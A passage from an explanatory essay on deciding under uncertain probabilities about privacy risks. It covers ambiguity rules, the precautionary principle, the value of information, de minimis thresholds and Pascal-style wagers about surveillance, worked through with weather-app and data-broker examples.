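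Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the result at the person's best estimate and the worst result, with more weight on the best estimate the more confident they are in it. If the user's best estimate of misuse is 6%, they should pay only if that weight is below one half. This rule ties caution more closely to evidence because confidence in an estimate, unlike optimism, ought to grow as evidence comes in.

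### The Bayesian reply

Here, a *Bayesian* is someone who assigns a single probability to everything and minimises expected cost. One who considers every value from 2% to 10% equally likely averages them to 6%. The expected cost is then $30 for the free app and $35 for the paid app, so this user keeps the free app.

The result of treating every value as equally likely depends on how the user describes the question, so the method is not neutral. They could also say that one profile in every N leads to misuse, with N between 10 and 50. If every value of N is equally likely, the average chance of misuse is about 4%, because most of those values correspond to a low chance. If the paid app costs $20, the user keeps the free one either way. But if it cost $12, it would be worth buying at 6%, where it prevents $15 of harm, and not at 4%, where it prevents about $10.

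It is also odd to derive a precise price from vague evidence. At 6%, the user should be willing to pay $14.99 for the paid app but not $15.01. Elga makes this complaint about people who believe in ranges but act on the midpoint. He argues that evidence too thin to fix a probability should also be too thin to fix a price.

A Bayesian can reply that the evidence doesn't fix either of them. Elga's view allows two rational people to have different probabilities on the same evidence, as long as each has a single probability. The user's 6% is then a working judgement, and they can improve it by asking whether 4% or 8% would fit better with what they know. Keeping to one figure also stops them from turning down pairs of bets that guarantee a profit.

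Ranges also have a practical drawback, which BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* calls inertia. Suppose someone's range for whether an app shares data runs from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and zero odds stay at zero whatever the multiplier, so an audit that provided strong but inconclusive evidence would leave the range as wide as before. Someone who started at 50% would learn a lot from the same audit. To learn anything, the person with the range has to rule out the extremes first, which requires a judgement much like the one they were trying to avoid.

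Because there are only two apps and the cost of each rises in a straight line with the chance of misuse, the rules differ only in which point in the range they compare with the break-even figure of 8%. Maxmin uses 10%. Averaging uses 6%, and minimax regret always gives the same answer as the midpoint in a choice like this. Hurwicz's rule can use any point from 2% to 10%, depending on the weight. A user following any of these rules would pay if the range were 9% to 15% and keep the free app if it were 1% to 7%. A user who can raise the bottom of the range above 8%, or lower the top below it, therefore doesn't have to choose between the rules.

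### The precautionary principle

Regulators who face unknown probabilities often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which comes from environmental law. Under its weak form, uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, limits this to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator following the weak form couldn't put off a rule on location data just because the chance of misuse might be anywhere from 2% to 10%, but would still have to show that the rule was worth its cost.

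In its strong form, the principle requires people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Under such a rule, the weather company might have to prove that misuse was below some limit before it could sell anyone's location, so it couldn't sell while the evidence was unclear.

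Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, apply the precautionary principle to organisations that remove names from a dataset and then publish it. Someone may later identify the people in it by matching it with other records. Narayanan and colleagues argue that nobody can know how likely this is, because it depends on techniques and datasets that don't exist yet. Nobody can take the data back either, so the danger keeps growing. Yet *Who's responsible for checking how data is de-identified?* (Responsible Data, 2015) explains that the burden is currently on privacy advocates to show that a particular dataset isn't safe. Narayanan and colleagues want organisations to stop relying on de-identification alone. They contrast it with techniques like differential privacy, whose protection doesn't depend on what anyone invents later. This is a fairly mild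 use of the principle, since organisations can meet the demand with existing mathematics.

Thierer (2014), in *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, argues that precaution has already gone too far. He objects that privacy rules can treat new services as harmful until proven safe, and may leave people paying for things they now get free. He would rather teach people about privacy and give them better tools. But education helps little with facts that a company keeps secret, and the chance of misuse depends mostly on such facts.

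The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own, so the strong principle forbids them too. A ban on selling location data might end free weather apps, and some people who can't afford $20 would miss storm warnings. The paid app requires a name and a payment card, which the free one didn't, and a thief could steal those. Taken literally, the strong principle rules out the free app, the paid app and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

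The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has answered this in two ways. In *Five Charges against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he and his co-authors say that regulators should also apply the principle to precautions themselves, and reject those that might do serious harm. In *How Extreme Is the Precautionary Principle?* (2020), he argues that critics attack a version that hardly any official document contains. The versions in treaties and European law let governments act on incomplete scientific evidence of a danger, but don't require them to ban everything that could conceivably cause harm.

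Hansson's answer works well for the weak form. Traffic logs showing that an app sends out precise coordinates are evidence of a danger, even if they don't show how often misuse follows, but merely imagining that a forecast could somehow lead to blackmail is not. Once the risks of a precaution count as well, though, a regulator has to compare them with the risks of doing nothing. The principle doesn't provide a way to do this, so the regulator would need one of the rules above or a single probability estimate.

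### What it is worth to find out

The user could try to learn more instead of choosing a rule. The *value of information* is how much better off someone can expect to be by learning something before they decide.

Suppose the chance of misuse is either 2% or 10%, and the user thinks these equally likely. Without further information, they keep the free app, at an average cost of $30. If they could find out which figure was true, they would keep the free app at 2%, costing $10, and switch at 10%, costing $45, for an average of $27.50. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth $2.50 to this user. It is worth so little because even at 10%, keeping the free app costs only $5 more than switching.

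A less reliable answer is worth less than that. If a privacy rating is right 80% of the time, a user who sees a bad rating should put the chance of misuse at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. That is just above the break-even point, so they switch and save about $1. Since half of all ratings are bad, the rating is worth 50 cents on average. If it were right only 75% of the time, a bad rating would raise the estimate to exactly 8%, the break-even point. The rating would then be worth nothing, because information has value in this sense only if it could change what someone does.

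These sums support *disclosure duties*, which make companies publish what they do with data, when many people share the same uncertainty. No single user would investigate a weather company for $2.50, but if 50 million users were in the same position, a reliable answer would be worth $125 million to them in total, and one audit could supply it. A notice that takes five minutes to read uses up the whole $2.50 if the user's time is worth $30 an hour, so a short rating from a trustworthy auditor may do more good than a full account. A company that has to publish its misuse rate also has a reason to lower it, and the $2.50 doesn't include that benefit.

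*Access rights*, which let people see the data that an organisation holds about them, help with a different kind of uncertainty. People can't learn from a published average whether a company has built a profile of them. For a user of the free app, the chance is 10% a year. Suppose the user could get a profile corrected or removed for $100 worth of effort, which would prevent all the harm from it. At a 6% chance of misuse, a profile that exists has an expected harm of $300. If the user doesn't know whether there is a profile, the expected harm is only $30, so spending the $100 isn't worthwhile. If the user can check first, they spend the $100 only when there is a profile to fix, which saves them an expected $200. Because there is a 10% chance of finding a profile, the right to check is worth $20, minus the effort of asking.

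That $20 depends on the user knowing whom to ask and being able to act on the answer. Someone who learns that a broker has profiled them, but can't correct the profile or otherwise protect themselves, gains nothing by this calculation. They may still want to know, for the reasons that make secret profiling seem wrong even when it does no harm.

### Waiting when data can't be taken back

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 how a government should decide whether to develop a piece of wilderness. The government can wait and build later, but it can't undo the development once it has built. If it may learn more in the meantime, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, called *option value*, because it keeps both choices open. Sharing data is similar, since a person can hand over their records later but often can't get them back.

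Suppose the weather app offers better forecasts for five years to users who upload their old location history. The better forecasts are worth $7 a year to a user. The expected harm is either $2 or $10 a year, with equal chances, and a court case will reveal which in a year's time. Uploading now gives an average gain of $1 a year, or $5 in total, so it passes the ordinary expected-harm test. But a user who waits can upload only if the expected harm turns out to be $2. The user then gains $5 a year for the remaining four years, or $20. Since there is a half chance of this, the average gain from waiting is $10. Waiting is therefore better, even though the user misses a year of better forecasts.

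This argument for waiting depends on the court case. If nobody will reveal anything, as often happens with hidden practices, the user who waits loses a year's gain of $1. Refusing can also do irreversible harm. Someone who withholds their records while waiting for better evidence about a health app may miss an early diagnosis, and uploading the records later won't make up for that.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended the use of probability ranges, included a preference for keeping options open in his decision rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person first keeps every option that is best at some probability in the range. Among those, they prefer the ones that leave the most choices open, and they consider the worst case last. Both weather apps pass the first test. The second arguably favours the paid app, because the user can switch to the free one next year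 but can't take back location data that a company has already sold.

A *deletion right* lets people make an organisation erase their data, which makes sharing less final. Suppose the user uploads now and can erase everything if the court case goes badly. If the case goes well, they gain $25 over five years. If it goes badly, they lose $3 in the first year and then stop. The average is $11, which is $1 more than they would get by waiting. The right is therefore worth only $1 to someone who could have waited, but $6 to someone who has to decide at once. It helps most when people can't put off sharing, as with an employer or a hospital, or when they shared their data before anyone knew of the danger.

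All this assumes that deletion works. After bad news, keeping the data in place for four more years would bring $28 in forecasts and $40 in expected harm, so deleting it is worthwhile only if that prevents more than 70% of the harm. If the weather company has already sold copies to brokers who account for half of the harm, erasing its own copy would prevent only the other half, and the right to delete doesn't help this user. A deletion right is much more useful if it also covers copies held by others. California's Delete Act of 2023 partly does this by letting residents send a single request to every data broker registered in the state, though it can't reach brokers who never register or thieves who already have a copy.

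## Whether a small probability may be treated as zero

All these calculations give some weight to even a very small risk. Many people would rather give it none. Their argument goes like this:

1. The chance that someone will profile a given user and misuse the profile is very small.
2. It is reasonable to treat a very small chance as zero.
3. Something with no chance of happening shouldn't affect what the user does.
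4. So the possibility of misuse shouldn't affect what the user does.

The first premise is often true of the misuse of data, but not of its collection. The third is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the second.

The weaker argument that a precaution costs too much often leads to the same behaviour as treating the chance of harm as zero. Suppose the chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000 a year and the loss would be $5,000. The expected harm is 5 cents a year, so it isn't worth paying $20 for another app, even though the chance isn't zero.

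The two arguments lead to different advice when a precaution takes almost no effort. A user who could remove the risk with a penny's worth of effort should do so under the weaker argument, but not if the risk counts as zero. The arguments also differ when there are many small risks, because a thousand harms of 5 cents add up to $50 unless each is treated as zero.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, similarly distinguish accepting a risk from ignoring it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine works well. But someone who ignores a risk excludes it from consideration before comparing their options.

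### The de minimis principle

The second premise is a version of the *de minimis principle*, the rule that people may ignore a risk below some threshold when making a decision. The name comes from a legal maxim meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

Regulators have used such thresholds for decades. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, collects American examples. The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if it adds less than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a highly exposed person. The workplace safety agency doesn't regulate a carcinogen if a worker's lifetime risk is well below 1 in 1,000. Engineers who design a levee for the "100-year flood" ignore larger floods, although the chance of one is 1% every year.

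These thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so it isn't obvious how to choose one. The philosopher Martin Peterson surveyed the options in 2002, and Lundgren and Stefánsson summarise his findings. The simplest option is to pick a number, such as 1 in a million. But Peterson saw no reason to ignore a risk of exactly 1 in a million while considering one that is 0.001% larger.

Another option is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever establish whether it had done any harm. Peterson rejected this because two equal risks can differ in how easy they are to detect. The rule would be especially bad for profiling, since a company could make a risk count as negligible just by hiding what it did with the data.

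Some people would instead ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But natural risks, such as radon, a radioactive gas found in some buildings, can be serious. Other risks, including profiling, have no natural counterpart. A regulator could compare a new tracker with the tracking that already exists, but each new tracker would then raise the limit for the next. If a tracker may add as much risk as there is already, the first could double the total and the second could double it again.

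Peterson argues that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but many men are clearly bald or clearly not. Likewise, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million may be borderline, while Peterson thinks 1 in a trillion is clearly negligible.

### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt even that. If 10²⁰ people each faced a 1 in a trillion risk of death, about 100 million of them would die. They conclude that any sensible threshold must depend on how many people face the risk, and that this leads to a dilemma.

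Suppose a chemical gives everyone in a country of 10 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying. The country has 1,000 towns of 10,000 people, and each town council decides for itself whether to ignore the risk. The chance of a death in any one town is about 1%, which every council dismisses as negligible. Together, the councils have ignored a chemical that is expected to kill about ten people across the country and has an over 99.99% chance of killing at least one.

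The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone at once. But the regulator would then also have to consider future generations and any other chemicals people introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody with ordinary powers of prediction could do this.

A single person can fall into the same trap as the councils. Suppose someone uses 200 online services, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a misuse of their data this year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one misuse is

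1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The expected number of misuses is 0.2 a year. At $5,000 each, the expected harm is $1,000 a year. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 500 would ignore the risk from each of the 200 services, and so would treat the $1,000 expected harm as zero.

Another approach is to limit the total risk instead. A book from the National Academies Press describes regulators who set a threshold for a group of hazards together, so that the small risks facing any one person can't add up without limit. A user who would tolerate a total risk of 1 in 1,000 could allow each of 200 services a risk of about 1 in 200,000. This method is rough, and the user would have to divide the total again after joining another service. Still, it suggests that Lundgren and Stefánsson ask for too much when they require a calculation that covers everyone over all time, since a regulator can guard against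 the most obvious kinds of accumulation without one.

### What correlation changes

The 18% figure assumes that misuse at one service doesn't make misuse at another more likely. In practice, many services send data to the same brokers. Suppose all 200 services send their data to one broker, and misuse happens only if someone hacks that broker, which has a 0.1% chance. The chance of any misuse is then 0.1% instead of 18%, but a hacker would get the data from all 200 services at once.

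The expected number of misused records is 0.2 in both cases. Whether the single hack is better for the user depends on what the records contain, because different kinds of data can do more damage together than apart.

Correlation matters in a different way to a regulator. If 100 million people each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of harm each year, about 1,000 of them will be harmed annually, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a hack that harms 1 in 1,000 people. Each person's risk is still 1 in 100,000 and the average is still 1,000 victims a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no victims, and in the remaining year there are 100,000.

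A regulator who reviewed ten years of the second pattern would have a 90% chance of finding no harm, and might well decide that the risk was negligible. A near-certain harm, like the death that the town councils ignored, arises only if the individual risks are at least partly independent. If they are strongly correlated, the councils would be ignoring a small chance of a disaster, which doesn't seem much better.

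### Options that only look equal

Lundgren and Stefánsson's other main objection applies even when there is only one risk. Suppose a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground. They are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance of such a child visiting is below the threshold and the committee ignores it, the committee has to rank the paints as equally safe. But the harmless paint is the right choice because it *dominates* the other, which in decision theory means that it is never worse and could be better.

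The same applies to the earlier choice between two otherwise identical weather apps. However unlikely misuse is, a user has no reason to pick the one that sends data to more companies.

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They observe that most of the debate treats risk as a matter of probability, and they also consider approaches based on uncertainty. Under such an approach, an analyst might ignore a risk only if there was strong evidence that its probability was low. This would stop people from dismissing most privacy risks, because the evidence about misuse is so limited.

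Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) stand by their dilemma in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. They had already argued in their earlier paper that the same problems return at any level of uncertainty for which someone sets a threshold. That seems right, since a chemical whose risk is known for certain to be 1 in a million can still kill ten people in a country of 10 million.

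### Ranking risks by abnormality

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith accepts that small risks can be ignored but doesn't measure them by probability. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, even though they might kill a pedestrian on the way. They wouldn't get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if it had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive. A probability threshold can't explain why they would refuse the less probable risk.

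Smith's reason is that a death on the drive would be *abnormal*, meaning that it would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes. If the fatal ticket came up, there would be nothing to explain, because some ticket had to come up. On Smith's theory, people may ignore any outcome that is abnormal enough and weigh the rest by probability in the usual way.

This also solves a problem about how people describe risks. Suppose a wall has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, someone drilling into the wall could ignore each kind but not asbestos in general, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. A company could likewise split misuse into stalking, fraud, unfair prices and so on until each was below the threshold. Abnormality doesn't allow this, because

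abnormality of (A or B) = the lower of the abnormality of A and the abnormality of B

Finding one kind of asbestos or the other needs no more explanation than finding the less surprising kind.

Applied to profiling, Smith's theory would let a user ignore the risk from a rogue employee but not from a data broker or a thief, whatever the probabilities. If an employee at a well-run company evaded its controls to look up an ex-partner, that would need a special explanation. A broker's sale of a user's data would not, even if it rarely happens to a given user, because selling data is the broker's ordinary business. Being picked by a thief who chooses victims at random from a stolen list also needs no special explanation, since the thief is in effect running a lottery.

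Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) that abnormality is a poor guide to what matters. A risk can be abnormal but common, or abnormal but cheap to treat, like the hormone disorder Addison's disease. Extreme levels of radon are both more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate ones, so people might ignore the worst cases. The paint problem also remains, because the children's condition could be abnormal as well as rare.

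Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but a rash would change that. A high radon level would need special explanation if tests had come back clear, but not if the only evidence was that levels are low on average. Smith accepts that the theory lets people ignore some extremely severe outcomes, and thinks it should.

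For the paints, Smith suggests a tie-break. If two options look equal when abnormal outcomes are ignored, people should count those outcomes and choose the option with the better expected result. The committee then picks the harmless paint. But if the harmless paint costs a penny more, there is no tie, and a committee that ignores the cancer risk will buy the cheaper one. Smith's theory allows people to count abnormal risks but doesn't require it, so the committee could defend either choice, though most parents would probably expect a firmer answer.

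Smith himself raises a harder problem, in which twenty supports hold up a damaged roof that will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any single failure would be both unlikely and abnormal. The small probabilities of failure add up, but a collapse is still at least as abnormal as the least abnormal single failure. The theory could therefore permit someone to move in without considering that the roof might fall, and Smith leaves this problem unsolved.

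The person with 200 online services may be in the same position. If every service has good security, a breach at any particular one would need a special explanation, and so would the occurrence of at least one breach among them. Yet on the earlier figures, the chance of at least one breach is 18%. Under Smith's theory, people can't hide a risk by splitting it up, but they can still overlook the accumulation of separate risks.

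### Saving effort

Adler finds no moral justification for a perfectly rational person with unlimited time to use thresholds. Such a person would weight every outcome in proportion to its probability, and the weight would not suddenly drop to zero, however small the probability.

Rights don't seem to require a threshold either. Adler imagines someone who plays Russian roulette with another person for fun, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills the victim, the low probability is no excuse. The philosopher David McCarthy, whom Adler discusses, holds that imposing any risk of death on someone infringes their rights, but that large enough benefits can justify it. Applied to data, this view would let the delivery company store addresses, despite the small risk of snooping, because people want their parcels and not because the risk is below some threshold.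 An equally small risk taken for no good reason would still be wrong.

Adler thinks people's limited time could justify some thresholds for ignoring small risks. An agency that uses a quick test to screen out tiny risks can spend longer on the others. But saving effort isn't enough by itself, since deciding by coin toss would save even more. A threshold of 1 in 10 would be far too high, and many ignored outcomes could together be quite likely. It is also hard to check whether a shortcut is worthwhile, because finding out what it gets wrong in a particular case requires the full calculation it was supposed to avoid. Adler therefore calls saved effort only a "potential" justification.

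For a single user with a single app, treating a small risk as zero is still fairly reasonable. If ten minutes of thought is worth $5 to someone, they shouldn't spend it on a risk that costs them 5 cents a year. They don't need an exact probability, only good reason to believe that the expected harm is well below $5. But they should consider the combined risk from all their apps at least once. With 200 services and a misuse risk of 1 in 100,000 at each, the expected harm is $10 a year, which may not justify an hour spent changing settings. If the risk at each is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1,000 a year, and the hour is clearly worth it.

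### Why a regulator may disagree with a user

As with the weather app, a harm that is trivial for each user can be large in total. If 100 million people each face that 5-cent expected harm, the total is $5 million a year. A user can reasonably decide that the risk isn't worth thinking about, but a regulator can't, because it could study the problem for $500,000, or half a cent per person.

The regulator still shouldn't always act. If a rule made every user spend a dollar's worth of time on a consent form, it would cost $100 million to prevent at most $5 million of harm. Adding up the harm across 100 million users doesn't change the comparison if the cost grows in proportion. The regulator has a better case when one change protects everybody, for example if a company could stop sending out precise locations by spending $1 million on new software.

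The user and the regulator can therefore both be right, even if they agree on every probability. Users may leave their privacy settings alone because they have noticed that changing them isn't worthwhile for any one person, so a company can't conclude that its data practices are harmless because hardly any users change them.

### Privacy nicks

A small intrusion might also matter because it makes larger ones more likely. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* that American law helps to make surveillance normal by ignoring small encroachments, which they call "nicks", after death by a thousand cuts. A nick is a use of technology that exposes people's information slightly more but carries little or no risk of immediate harm. One example is Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by scanning its owner's face. Using face recognition to stalk someone is a "chop", which does serious harm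 at once.

According to Hartzog and colleagues, the law mostly responds to chops. Courts look for concrete harm, often assume that people who appear in public have given up their privacy, and consider each act separately. The law also tends to protect only as much privacy as people reasonably expect. If nicks get people used to being watched, people will expect less privacy, the law will protect less, and companies can go further. This legal standard weakens in the same way as a threshold based on the existing amount of tracking.

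If they are right, the earlier calculations leave out part of the harm. Suppose a new doorbell camera does 10 cents of expected harm to each neighbour and also raises the chance that the town will adopt face recognition by one percentage point. If face recognition would do each resident $200 of harm, the expected indirect harm is $2 each, or 20 times the direct harm, but nobody has measured how much a camera actually raises that chance.

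Hartzog and colleagues support it partly with psychology. In experiments that weren't about surveillance, people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and to judge things more normal when they are common. Hartzog and colleagues concede that it is uncertain whether being watched makes people approve of surveillance, and that the ideal studies would follow people over time.

They also point to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera that met a public backlash after its launch in 2013. Later smart glasses from other companies have caused more excitement than alarm. This fits the theory that exposure makes people more tolerant, but the products also changed, so one comparison can't show that exposure was the cause. The recovery in Bing searches after the Snowden disclosures is also ambiguous, because people may have got used to surveillance or just stopped thinking about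 it.

Some evidence suggests that tracking can spread without people finding it more acceptable. In 2018, after Americans had carried mobile phones for decades, the US Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to phone location records. California and the European Union also passed stricter privacy laws while tracking was spreading. Hartzog and colleagues reply that surveillance kept growing despite such laws. But cheaper cameras and the profits from data could explain that growth without any change in what people find acceptable. People may also be resigned to tracking and still vote to restrict it.

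A more convincing part of the argument, which they take from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, doesn't depend on psychology. A town that installs cameras to deter crime has already bought much of what it needs for face recognition. As the software gets cheaper, opponents will find it harder to argue against adding it. Similarly, once an app contains advertising code, sharing one more type of data costs its owner almost nothing.

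The two mechanisms give lawmakers different priorities. Face ID keeps an encrypted face scan on the phone, so it gives Apple no database of faces to reuse later. That makes it one of the least worrying nicks if the main danger is cheap upgrades, but it may be one of the worst if the main danger is habit, because so many people use it every day. Hartzog and colleagues favour design rules and outright bans, and don't want lawmakers to wait for long-term studies, in case surveillance has become too normal by then. The case for acting early is strongest for equipment like the town's cameras, because lawmakers can see what an upgrade would do without predicting how people will feel about it.

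## Arguments from very large harms

People who refuse to ignore small probabilities can make the opposite mistake. If a harm is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can seem to justify any precaution. In the best-known argument of this kind, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live piously even if they doubt that God exists, because they would give up only some earthly pleasures and might gain eternal happiness.

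Two modern versions of Pascal's wager about surveillance reach opposite conclusions. In one, any chance of a terrorist attack justifies watching everybody. In the other, any chance that a technology company intends harm makes it safest to trust the company with nothing.

### Any chance of an attack

Danks (2014), in *A Modern Pascal's Wager for Mass Electronic Surveillance*, reconstructs the first argument in order to criticise it. Opponents of mass surveillance mostly talk about rights, while supporters talk about consequences. Most people agree that terrible enough consequences can override a right, as when killing one person would save a billion. Supporters could therefore win the argument by showing that the alternative to surveillance is terrible enough. But they have little evidence of how likely or how bad the worst attacks would be, because those attacks haven't happened. According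 to Danks, they rely on the size of the stakes instead:

| | Terrorists plan an attack | Terrorists don't plan an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | +∞ − C = +∞ | L − C |
| No mass surveillance | −∞ | L |

L is the value of ordinary life and C is the cost of violating people's rights. If p is the probability that terrorists are planning an attack, then

expected value of surveillance = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (L − C) = ∞

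If an attack would be infinitely bad, then any chance of one makes the expected value of going without surveillance infinitely bad, which outweighs any finite loss of privacy. The argument therefore doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is or how much privacy is worth.

Danks admits that the table is an exaggeration, since nobody thinks an attack would be infinitely bad. But he thinks people argue as if it would be when they call for "whatever is necessary" to prevent another one.

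His first objection is that when the stakes are finite, their sizes matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 20% chance of happening this year and would do $10 billion of harm. A surveillance programme costs $1 billion a year, counting both money and lost privacy. If it lowers the chance of an attack to 5%, it prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm and is worth having. If it lowers the chance only to 15%, it prevents $500 million, so it isn't worth having. The real cost is hard to measure, partly because it includes whatever else the government could have done with the money.

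Danks considers his second objection more important. The table is based on the assumption that surveillance makes a successful attack less likely, but surveillance could also cause resentment or fear that leads to more attacks. If the programme raised the chance from 20% to 22%, the country would spend $1 billion to add $200 million of expected harm.

Surveillance could also fail by producing too many false leads. The no-fly algorithm described earlier flagged 11,000 people, of whom 1,000 were terrorists. If analysts have time to investigate only 1,100 of these people, chosen at random, they will find about 100 terrorists. A targeted programme that produced 1,100 leads, a quarter of them correct, would find 275.

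Danks concludes only that "the details matter" and that supporters of mass surveillance have to argue for their numbers. He doesn't claim that mass surveillance is wrong, and neither objection shows that it is.

### Any chance of a malicious company

Pitt, in *Shifting Public Discourse on Technological Acceptability*, imagines a dominant internet company called DayterGrabbas. Its code of conduct tells employees "Don't do Evil", but outsiders can't tell whether it means this. Nobody can opt out either, short of living like a medieval hermit. Each user has to bet on whether to be "paranoid", in the everyday sense of very mistrustful:

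| | The company plans to do evil | The company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| User is paranoid | Keeps control of data, identity and privacy | Loses nothing |
| User isn't paranoid | Loses all three | Gains nothing |

This table doesn't depend on infinite values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds the same structure in an earlier argument of Pascal's and calls it *superdominance*: the worst result of one option is at least as good as the best result of the other, and the first option is better in at least one case. A user who accepts the table doesn't need to know how likely the company is to do evil, as long as the chance isn't zero.

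The argument's weak point is its claim that a paranoid user loses nothing if the company is honest. Pascal imagined an opponent raising the same objection to wagering on God: "I may perhaps wager too much." Pitt concedes that users who share nothing miss out on personalised services and on services built from many people's data. He replies that a company could provide these while collecting only the data it needs and not selling it. But users have to choose among the services companies offer, and few free ones meet those conditions.

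Once caution has a cost, superdominance no longer holds and Danks's first objection applies. Suppose that being paranoid costs a user $200 a year in time and lost services, and that a malicious company would do them $5,000 of harm. Even if caution prevented all of that harm, it would be worthwhile only if the chance that the company is malicious were above 4%.

Danks's second objection also applies, because caution may not work. Pitt's paranoid user sets every available privacy option to its strictest level. But the company provides those options, and a malicious company might well ignore them, so they are least reliable when users most need them. If the settings stopped only a quarter of the harm, the break-even chance of malice would rise from 4% to 16%.

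Pitt himself points out that his conclusion follows because he built the argument to match Pascal's. He also worries that by calling cautious users paranoid, even to make a point, he accepts a label that makes reasonable concerns easy to dismiss. In his view, "What is now 'paranoia' is actually the old 'normal.'" He would rather treat concern about data as a civic responsibility.

He also notes that, unlike a decision about God in Pascal's wager, one person's decision to share data affects other people, because a company with enough people's records can work out a great deal about everyone else. Suppose sharing exposes a user to $5 of expected harm and brings them $8 of benefits, but also adds one cent of expected harm for each of 1,000 similar people. The user gains $3 and the others lose $10 in total, for a net loss of $7.

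Other people's sharing also affects those who hold back. According to Pitt, people who stay off the dominant platforms can find it hard to open accounts elsewhere and may face a kind of social exclusion. These disadvantages grow as more people share, which is another reason to doubt that caution has no downside.

### When the two wagers collide

A government surveillance system also collects personal data, and whoever runs it may be malicious. Someone persuaded by both wagers would therefore have to support the system and refuse to trust it with anything.

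Critics of Pascal make a similar point with the *many gods objection*. If one god might reward believers, another might punish them, and the same reasoning then supports incompatible religions. Danks's table likewise leaves out the possibility that a tyrant takes over the surveillance system. If that is also infinitely bad, the expected value of surveillance becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Getting an answer requires going back to finite harms and estimating how likely each one is.

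### Enormous harms with tiny probabilities

Even a finite harm can be large enough to dominate a calculation. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You don't believe it, but if you give the story any chance of being true, the stranger can raise the reward until paying has the better expected result.

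A dishonest seller of privacy software could do the same with the threat of a big enough catastrophe. If a customer thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that the seller's story is true, a $20 product is worth buying once the threatened loss exceeds $20 trillion.

The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore such stories because he proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake (*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, 2019). This resembles the de minimis principle, but Monton wants to keep enormous stakes from determining a decision, and his threshold is far lower than any regulator's. Kosonen reports that he suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but allows that reasonable people may choose differently. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought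 sensible people don't worry about.

Buffon's threshold would let a user ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance that a broker will misuse their data, but Monton's lower threshold would not. Monton's proposal therefore justifies ignoring the mugger's threat but is little help to someone who wants to stop thinking about data brokers.

### The price of every answer

Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023) show that any way of handling these cases has an unpleasant consequence. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies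 that night, because the final ticket, for 10^50,000 years, had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

There are three ways to respond:

- *Recklessness* means accepting the final ticket, and so giving up something certain for an almost non-existent chance of something enormous.
- *Timidity* means refusing one of the swaps, even though it offers vastly more for a tiny drop in probability.
- *Non-transitivity* means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first.

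The same problem arises with harms. A 99.9% chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than a certain year of it, a 99.8% chance of a hundred years seems worse still, and so on. A reckless person would therefore accept the certain year to avoid a 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10^50,000 years.

Recklessness leads back to the first wager. Someone who would give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a big enough finite reward should want the same chance of an infinite reward even more. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. They would keep funding research into how to achieve it even as they became nearly certain that it was impossible.

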